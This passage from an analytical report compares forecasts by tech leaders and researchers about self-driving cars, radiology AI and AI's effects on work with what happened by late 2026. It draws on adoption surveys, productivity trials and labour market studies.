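All four promises failed, but some were closer to the truth than others. Musk was right that somebody would run a driverless taxi service in 2020. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates Waymo's public launch in Phoenix to that year. Musk was wrong about his own company, where he had the best information. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to supervise it.

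Tesla had planned to improve a driver-assistance system until it no longer needed a driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this approach a "false summit", a mountaineering term for a nearer ridge that climbers can mistake for the top. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an incentive to criticize it, but the image fits Musk's forecast well. A car that drives itself nearly all the time can seem almost finished to its makers, yet it still needs a driver until it can handle the rare situations that remain.

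Ford's promise ended in 2022, when it closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI. Ford's management said then that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo is now a real business, though much smaller than it promised in 2018. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, it provided more than 500,000 trips a week and had about 4,000 vehicles in early November 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 American cities at the end of October, although Sacra counts 14.

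Half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day that Waymo had planned for about 2022. Waymo has fewer cars than it planned, and each makes about 18 trips a day instead of the 50 assumed in the 2018 plan. At the present rate, 20,000 cars would provide roughly 360,000 trips a day. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company aims to reach that fleet size by the end of 2027. Waymo also wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months.

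The company's recent expansion plans look optimistic too. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine.

Growth has also slowed. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that trend to a million by early 2026, but Waymo reported just over 400,000 that February. In California, which accounts for most of its rides, weekly rides reached a record of about 357,000 in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to regulators' figures. But the total for July to September was 3% lower than for the previous three months, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo had stopped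 using freeways for more than two months, resuming only at the end of July.

Hubbard also found that Waymo drove 47.9% of its California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1%. Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, or the company may have been using the cars to prepare for new areas. If the fleet outgrew demand, then demand could be replacing technology as the limit on Waymo's growth.

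There is strong evidence that Waymo's self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while its cars had about three. The comparison uses public crash reports, but Waymo chose the method, and the human figures exclude freeways.

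IIHS checked the claim independently, using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police. After these exclusions, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

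Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

### How much of the miss was capability?

Each miss is the sum of a capability error and a lag error, as in the bookkeeping example. Hinton and Musk both implied a lag close to zero. The table uses Hinton's first deadline and shows how much his result depends on what counts as doing better than a radiologist.

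| Forecast | Capability expected | Capability arrived | Capability error | Lag error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, if beating radiologists at one diagnosis is enough | 2021 | 2017 | 4 years too late | at least 9 years |
| Hinton, if software must read most scans alone at any hospital | 2021 | not shown by late 2026 | at least 5 years too early | none yet |
| Musk, Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | 2025 at the earliest | at least 5 years too early | about zero |

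On the first reading, Hinton underestimated AI and badly misjudged how quickly hospitals would adopt it. On the second, he overestimated AI, and his assumption about hospitals has not yet been tested. The second reading is closer to what he said, because a radiologist's job is to read whatever scan arrives. The drop in accuracy at new hospitals also suggests that the software caused much of the delay.

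Some hospital leaders disagree. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, says that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." According to the AuntMinnie opinion piece that quotes him, health system leaders blame regulations for preventing this. If they are right, part of the delay is now diffusion lag. The piece, written by a vendor, argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Katz's hospitals would save on wages, so neither side is neutral. Another benchmark would do less to settle the question than a trial at several hospitals in which software read ordinary scans alone and doctors checked the results afterwards.

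The identity assumes that the effect will eventually follow from the capability, which may not happen. If better software leads doctors to order so many more scans that hospitals never need fewer radiologists, there is no lag to measure. Hinton would then have been wrong about the effect itself, not just its timing.

Self-driving is a simpler case. Tesla had no robotaxi in 2020 because its cars could not do the job, not because regulators banned them or passengers refused to ride in them. Even in July 2026, IIHS wrote that no car could drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. Where cars could drive unaided, the public responded quickly. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's rides increased 25-fold in under two years, and that tens of thousands of people signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service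 opened there in September.

Institutions did sometimes matter. In 2023, California suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the business a year later. But the regulators were reacting to a dangerous failure of the car and to what Cruise had told them about it, so the suspension doesn't show that society was slow to accept a technology that worked.

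It is harder to tell how much of Waymo's own missed target was due to limited capability and how much to diffusion lag. Its cars worked in Phoenix in 2020, but Phoenix has wide, dry streets, and moving to San Francisco, to freeways and to colder cities required further technical progress. Waymo also had to buy cars, build depots, get permission and pay for it all. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The capability may still be incomplete by Karger and colleagues' strict standard, which includes cost.

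The self-driving promises are good evidence that company leaders can overestimate their own technology, which counts against the common view that insiders forecast capabilities well. They are weak evidence that insiders misjudge social impact. The main exception is Zimmer's prediction about Lyft, which would have required an entire business to change rapidly even if the cars had been ready.

### What two famous failures can show

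People remember these forecasts because they failed. Suppose insiders made 200 dated predictions in the 2010s. Whether 20 or 180 of them failed, journalists could pick the two most embarrassing failures, so a couple of famous mistakes are almost no evidence of how accurate insiders are overall. A fair test would start from a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known.

The two cases still illustrate how such mistakes happen, and anyone judging a new forecast can check for the same errors. Hinton generalized from a task that software did well to the work of a whole profession. Musk treated a system that worked most of the time as nearly finished.

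Radiology and driving are also unusually prone to long delays, because a mistake in either can kill someone and both have strict rules about who may do the work. A program that drafts marketing copy faces few such obstacles, so it could spread much faster.

The failures also don't show that outsiders would have done better. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy commentator, said in 2017 that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). Emanuel, who knew hospitals far better than Hinton did, made much the same mistake.

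## How fast is AI being adopted, and what effects can be measured?

AI has spread quickly outside radiology and driving, which have more safety rules than most jobs. By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. But it assisted with only about 6% of working hours, and in November only a quarter of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

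### Many users, few hours

The most useful series comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share who use generative AI has risen from 45% to 62% since then, and that the share of workers who use it in their jobs has risen from 33% to 45%.

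The three economists also estimate the share of the country's working hours that involves AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1% for late 2024 and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. The 6.3% figure would result if 39% of workers used AI for about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. In a separate survey reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), the median user spent five hours a week with AI.

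The "half of workers" in headlines about AI use usually includes people who rarely use it. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% daily.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who use it in their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
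| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Working hours in which people use it | 4.1% (November 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Working time that people say it saves | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |

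The estimate of hours is the least certain. People don't time their use of AI, so the survey asks them to choose a range. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that in November 2024, 32% of recent users said they spent at least an hour per workday using AI, and another 47% said 15 to 59 minutes. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming conclude only that the true share of hours in late 2024 was between 1% and 7%. If people's answers are wrong in the same way each time, the trend is more reliable than the level.

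The AI-assisted share of working hours has been growing by roughly 30% a year. At that rate it would reach about 20% by the end of 2030, roughly in line with the 18% that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast for that year. If it instead keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only 12% or 13%. Less than two years of data is too little to tell which pattern the growth is following.

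Better models have not visibly increased the time workers save per hour of AI use. Workers reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of use in late 2024 and about 21 minutes in 2026. This may be because new users are less skilled than early ones or have jobs that suit AI less well. Many people also use AI for simple tasks. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the most common use at work was searching for information or technical help, followed by writing and generating ideas.

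Few workers rely on AI for the main parts of their jobs. The St. Louis Fed's September article breaks occupations into detailed tasks and finds that for fewer than 3% of these tasks, more than half of the people who do them say AI regularly helps. How well AI suits a job is also a poor guide to how many of its workers use it. A common measure of suitability predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 17% do. The researchers attribute gaps like this to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. By contrast, almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double the predicted share.

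People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users doing similar work. If that is because they have learned what it is good for, use will deepen as today's beginners gain experience. But the difference may also exist because keen users started earlier.

### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). It then asked about use in "any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18%. The older series ended with that change, so the latest figure for firms that use AI in production is a year old.

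Measured by the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose by almost half in a year, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau changed the wording again during October. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order had led it to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. The change doesn't seem to have confused many businesses, since the share using AI went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

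Most American firms are very small, and small firms use AI less, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms. Willison's chart shows that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, and they employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Surveys of executives give even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four rich countries used AI, though the executives surveyed used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

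Firms have been good at forecasting their own adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and roughly that many were by the end of June. The following winter, 22% expected to be using it six months later, and by July almost 22% were. These are impact forecasts, mostly by people with no special knowledge of AI. They covered only half a year, and managers know whether their firm has a budget, a contract and staff who want the tool.

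Outsiders reading the same data have sometimes spotted slowdowns that didn't last. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI. Hartley and colleagues also found that AI use at work levelled off late that year, with a similar plateau in Google searches for chatbots. Use by firms and workers has since risen in both of the longer-running surveys.

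### Compared with computers and the internet

Generative AI has gained users much faster than the internet or personal computers did. According to the first estimates, nearly 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compares this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* takes into account that newer technologies have tended to spread faster. Extending that trend to 2022 gives a typical adoption time of about ten years, but 30% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after about two and a half years.

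Much of this advantage comes from earlier technologies that people already had when chatbots arrived. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to use a personal computer, while a chatbot is free to try on a phone its owner already has. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that AI also spread faster than the personal computer at work, but its lead there was smaller than in the general population. User counts also give equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and an accountant who spends all day in a spreadsheet. Hours of use are a better comparison for economic effects, but these surveys have no matching figures for the first years of the personal computer.

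### What happens when individuals use AI

Controlled studies usually find large gains on well-chosen tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing assignments and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners improved the most.

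The effect of using AI depends heavily on the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a problem designed to be beyond GPT-4. Those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. A company that measures only how fast its staff finish could easily overlook such failures.

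The best-known trial with a discouraging result is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

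METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected AI to cut completion time by 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. These two groups rarely answer the same question about AI's practical effects, and here both were wrong by almost the same amount. One small trial can't establish how the groups compare in general, and this one covered only skilled people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

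METR began a larger trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it reported that programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI than without it, and newly recruited programmers took 4% less. Both margins of error include times up to 9% longer, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gains were larger, because programmers' reluctance to work without AI had made the trial hard to run. Some refused to join if they might have to work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The tasks left in the trial were probably those on which AI helped least. This reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become more useful, but the first trial had shown that programmers could be sure of a benefit that didn't exist.

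### From tasks to the whole economy

The national effect of AI depends on both the gain per task and how much work involves AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman found gains of about 30% in customer support and software development, but no link between AI and productivity across the economy. A 30% saving on 6% of working hours would save just under 2% of all hours, close to the 2.2% that workers report saving.

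Even that much would be hard to see in official figures. Workers' reported time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If workers had spent all the extra time producing more, annual productivity growth would have been about a third of a percentage point higher, which is less than its normal variation. Some workers presumably kept part of the time for themselves or spent it waiting for colleagues. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but considers the signs debatable.

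In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Baslandze and colleagues found that when firms do report gains, these come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, which is a reason not to judge AI only by how many hours or jobs it saves.

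The effect of building data centres is easier to measure. Furman estimated it by using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare outcomes with and without the extra spending. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American output, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with higher share prices, the spending has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

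AI has probably reduced unemployment slightly so far, because the spending it has prompted supports jobs whether or not the models are useful. This effect could reverse. Furman calculates that if the boom in data centres and AI shares ended, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. His figures leave out any productivity gains from AI, and he stresses that they come from a single economic model. Spending elsewhere has been weak, partly because interest rates are higher than they would otherwise be. Factory construction, for example, fell 22% in a year after adjusting for costs.

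### Jobs

Researchers broadly agree that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but they disagree about whether AI is why young people are finding fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to it.

| Study | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | US payroll records, by age and occupation | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers |
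| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys of AI use, linked to official records of pay and hours | Young workers' employment fell in exposed jobs, but no more at firms that adopted AI |
| Banque de France | French hiring since late 2022 | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed jobs, while total headcount did not visibly fall |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian hiring | Youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure as well |
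| Hartley and colleagues | US job advertisements and household survey | No statistically significant change in advertisements or job losses in exposed occupations |

The gap in the American payroll data has widened from 13% in the first version of the study in 2025, according to Karger and colleagues, to 19% in the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* Payroll records can reveal a change in one age group that national averages would hide. They also let the researchers compare people at the same firm, so a firm that was shrinking for other reasons need not distort the result. But they don't show who uses AI. If something else reduced demand for junior programmers in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, the drop could look like an effect of AI.

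Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, can test that possibility because they know which Danish employers encouraged chatbot use. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2%. They found the decline among young workers too, but it was no larger where employers had adopted AI, which suggests another cause.

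Their test can also miss AI's effect on hiring at firms that don't use it. Such a firm may stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. An advertising agency may hire less because it loses business to a competitor that uses AI. The main results end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone.

The French and Canadian findings concern hiring, which usually changes before total employment because it is easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France reports a pattern much like the American one. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). If youth hiring has fallen even in jobs that AI can barely affect,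 a weak economy probably explains at least part of the fall. Both findings could be right, since a weak economy could reduce hiring of all young people while AI reduces it further in some jobs.

Other evidence is mixed. Karger and colleagues mention a study by Davis that found no fall in wages in the American sectors most exposed to AI, although employment there has lagged. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that industries using AI had shifted towards younger and less educated workers, though this result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, while SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* suggests that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties.

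AI has probably contributed to fewer openings for young people in some occupations, but nobody has shown how much. Even a real effect would be small relative to national employment. If people aged 22 to 25 hold about 7% of jobs and a fifth of those jobs are in the occupations most exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in that fifth would be less than 0.3% of all employment.

Most firms report that AI has not changed their total employment. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0% said it had reduced it, according to Tabarrok. The survey counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 50,000, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing these percentages much.

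Workers are far more pessimistic. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and that people who use it at work see a 25% chance. The estimate rises by about three percentage points for every extra ten hours of use per week, even among people in similar occupations. About 16% of workers lose a job for any reason in a normal year. For the average forecast to be right, AI alone would have to cause roughly two-thirds as many job losses as all causes do now. These workers don't build AI, but those who use it most expect the most disruption, as AI insiders are also said to.

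### Laws and elections

Political responses to AI have been easier to see in 2026 than effects on productivity. In November's US midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (2026) judged that AI was decisive in some local contests but decided few votes elsewhere. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states on restricting data centres, and voters opposed the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*).

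Campaigns and their supporters also used AI themselves, spending $187 million to promote AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count that Nieman Lab (2026) cites in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* The increase shows how quickly campaigns adopted a cheap tool, but it is not evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

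EU legislators acted within months on a visible harm that almost nobody defends, but postponed complicated rules for ordinary businesses by more than a year. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and that ban began to apply on 2 December.

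It is harder to say whether the public has become more worried about AI. At the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Local votes and fears about jobs suggest that this measure misses a good deal of concern. But people may vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity prices, and may still be happy to use chatbots.

### Which effects are fast, and which could the statistics miss?

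The table marks an indicator as fast if it has changed substantially since ChatGPT's release, slow if it has changed little, and unclear if the evidence conflicts or is too noisy.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | 62% of American adults | Fast |
| Firms using AI | 25%, up from 17% in a year | Fast |
| Working hours with AI | 6.3%, growing by roughly 30% a year | Fast, from a low base |
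| Time saved per hour of use | About 21 minutes, slightly less than in 2024 | Slow |
| Investment in data centres | 1.3% of GDP above trend | Fast |
| National productivity | Early signs of a small gain, but debatable | Unclear |
| Total employment | No visible fall due to AI | Slow |
| Youth employment in exposed jobs | Down, but studies disagree about the cause | Unclear |
| Local opposition to data centres | Won nearly all of 41 ballot measures | Fast |
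| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Slow |
| Public concern | Depends heavily on the question | Unclear |

Official statistics were not designed to track AI. Highfill and Samuels note that the US national accounts have no separate entry for it, so researchers have to infer its effects from changes in industries. A larger gap is that the statistics miss the benefits of free services. By the second quarter of 2026, 55% of working-age Americans used generative AI outside work, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. Someone who gets a good answer from a free chatbot instead of paying a tutor is better off, but measured GDP falls. Unmeasured spending on training and reorganisation, as in the productivity J-curve, may also hide some of the benefits to firms.

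Employment data cover the jobs people have and lose, but not the jobs companies would have created without AI. Researchers can only infer that these jobs are missing by comparing occupations or firms, so AI's effect on job creation could grow for some time before anyone can measure it confidently.

A newer problem is that the measure of working hours counts only the time people spend using AI. That made sense when someone had to ask for each answer and read it, but an agent that works through the night adds only the few minutes its user spent giving it instructions. If people hand over whole projects this way, the share of working hours with AI could level off or even fall while AI does much more of the work.

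## What have lab leaders predicted about work and growth, and what happened?

AI company leaders have predicted for years that agents would take over whole pieces of work, and some of their deadlines have passed. The table lists 15 dated statements by five leaders.

Most of the statements come from transcripts or from the leaders' own writing. Amodei made his March 2025 forecasts at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025) and his February 2026 forecasts in his interview with Patel. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published his in two essays, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*. Musk's 2026 forecast is in a World Economic Forum transcript, and his 2024 forecast is in Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning about unemployment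 and quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the rest, including two by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Type | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI will "probably" work as a mid-level engineer | Capability | End of 2025 | Too vague |
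| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | Impact | End of 2025 | Missed on output |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | Capability | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | Impact | September 2025 | Met at Anthropic, by his account |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | Impact | March 2026 | Too vague |
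| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | Impact | May 2030 | Open; unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI will probably produce novel insights | Capability | End of 2026 | Met |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI may have all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years | Capability | August 2035 | Open |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | The change will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster | Impact | None | Too vague |
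| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots will replace all jobs | Impact | 2030 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI will be smarter than any human | Capability | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI will do programming from start to finish | Capability | February 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Anthropic's revenue growth will slow somewhat in 2026 | Impact | End of 2026 | Open; no slowdown by October |
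| Amodei, February 2026 | AI revenue will reach trillions of dollars | Impact | End of 2029 | Open |

Of the seven capability forecasts, one came true, one failed, one is too vague to score and four are still open. Of the eight impact forecasts, one came true at least in part, one failed, two are too vague to score and four are still open. These results don't support the idea that lab leaders forecast capabilities better than impact, but four settled forecasts are too few to reliably show a difference.

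The sample is also skewed. Amodei made seven of the 15 statements, so the list is better evidence about him than about leaders in general. The Forecasting Research Institute quoted leaders to show how far their forecasts were from those of its expert panel, and journalists prefer bold forecasts to dull ones, so a leader who correctly predicted modest gains would probably be missing. The most important forecasts, about mass unemployment and the end of work, run until 2030.

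### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his forecast about code in reply to a question about jobs from the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asked whether AI would let people do much more or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income. Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that a programmer would still have to decide what the program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as those decisions were left to people, but he expected AI to take them over eventually.

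That week, Fortune (2025) wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development", though it also said programmers would still be needed. Axios similarly introduced Zuckerberg's statement by saying that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, but the words it quoted were about what Meta's AI would be able to do.

In February 2026, Amodei complained that people had misread the forecast, and he set out a series of milestones that are much further apart than they sound.

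| Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines | Amodei says this happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers |
| AI writes all the lines | Some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves |
| AI does 90% of engineers' tasks, including testing and writing memos | Amodei called AI "almost there" for software engineering in February 2026 |
| AI does all of today's tasks | Not reached; he thinks engineers could then move on to higher-level work |
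| Companies need 90% fewer engineers | Amodei expects this eventually, but job openings have been rising |

His forecast was about lines of code. It seems to have been right for Anthropic, although he didn't say whether the company reached 90% by September 2025, when the six months ended. He also recalled making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it eleven months earlier. It is unknown whether the forecast was right for the software industry as a whole, and an AI company is likely to use its own tools sooner than a bank does.

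Patel objected that the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, already write all the final code, and nobody concludes that they do all the work. Amodei agreed, calling the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He estimated that coding models were speeding up AI development by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. So if Anthropic did meet the forecast on time, AI was writing 90% of its code while speeding up its work by only about 5%.

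Both figures can be right. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, which frees 27% of the week. If the engineer then spends half of the freed time checking the AI's code, they save 13.5% of the week and can get about 16% more done.

This still doesn't tell us how many engineers a company will want. It could produce the same software with 13.5% fewer engineers, keep them all and produce more, or hire more if cheaper software attracts enough new customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed rose by more than 18% in the year to May 2026, while openings of all kinds fell by 4.3%. Part of the rise may be a recovery from the slump that followed the pandemic hiring boom. But anyone who took Amodei's sentence as a forecast of falling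 demand for engineers would have been wrong so far, although it was right about his own company.

### Unemployment

Amodei's warning about unemployment is harder to defend as a forecast, and also harder to refute. In Axios' paraphrase, which is the best-known wording, AI "could" raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. Taken literally, that claim could be true even if unemployment never rises that far. In the same interview, Amodei described a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Axios presented this as one very possible scenario and gave no probability.

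The earliest date in the range has passed. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar...* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It would have to rise by almost six percentage points by May 2030 to reach even the lower figure. That would be a large rise, but American unemployment went from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis.

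Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Anthropic's model, Claude, than among other workers. He found no occupation in which Claude handles every task. But like other researchers, he saw weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

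McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory looked only one year ahead. But if McCrory is right, the whole rise Amodei predicted would have to come between mid-2027 and May 2030. McCrory acknowledged that AI could bring much larger changes if it automated innovation.

Amodei's position has also shifted. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become perhaps ten times as productive. By June he was arguing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He could later point to whichever of these views proved correct, so his dated warning of May 2025 is the fairest to score.

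Altman has gone further and accepted the common view of insiders' forecasts. Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) reports that in May he called OpenAI's predictions about the technology "roughly right" and those about its social and economic effects "pretty wrong". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was delighted to be wrong. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he was referring to predictions from around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

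This testimony is useful because he was admitting an error. But he was judging his predictions from memory and did not say which jobs he had expected to disappear, or how many. Nobody can check how large the error was, or whether the technological predictions were roughly right.

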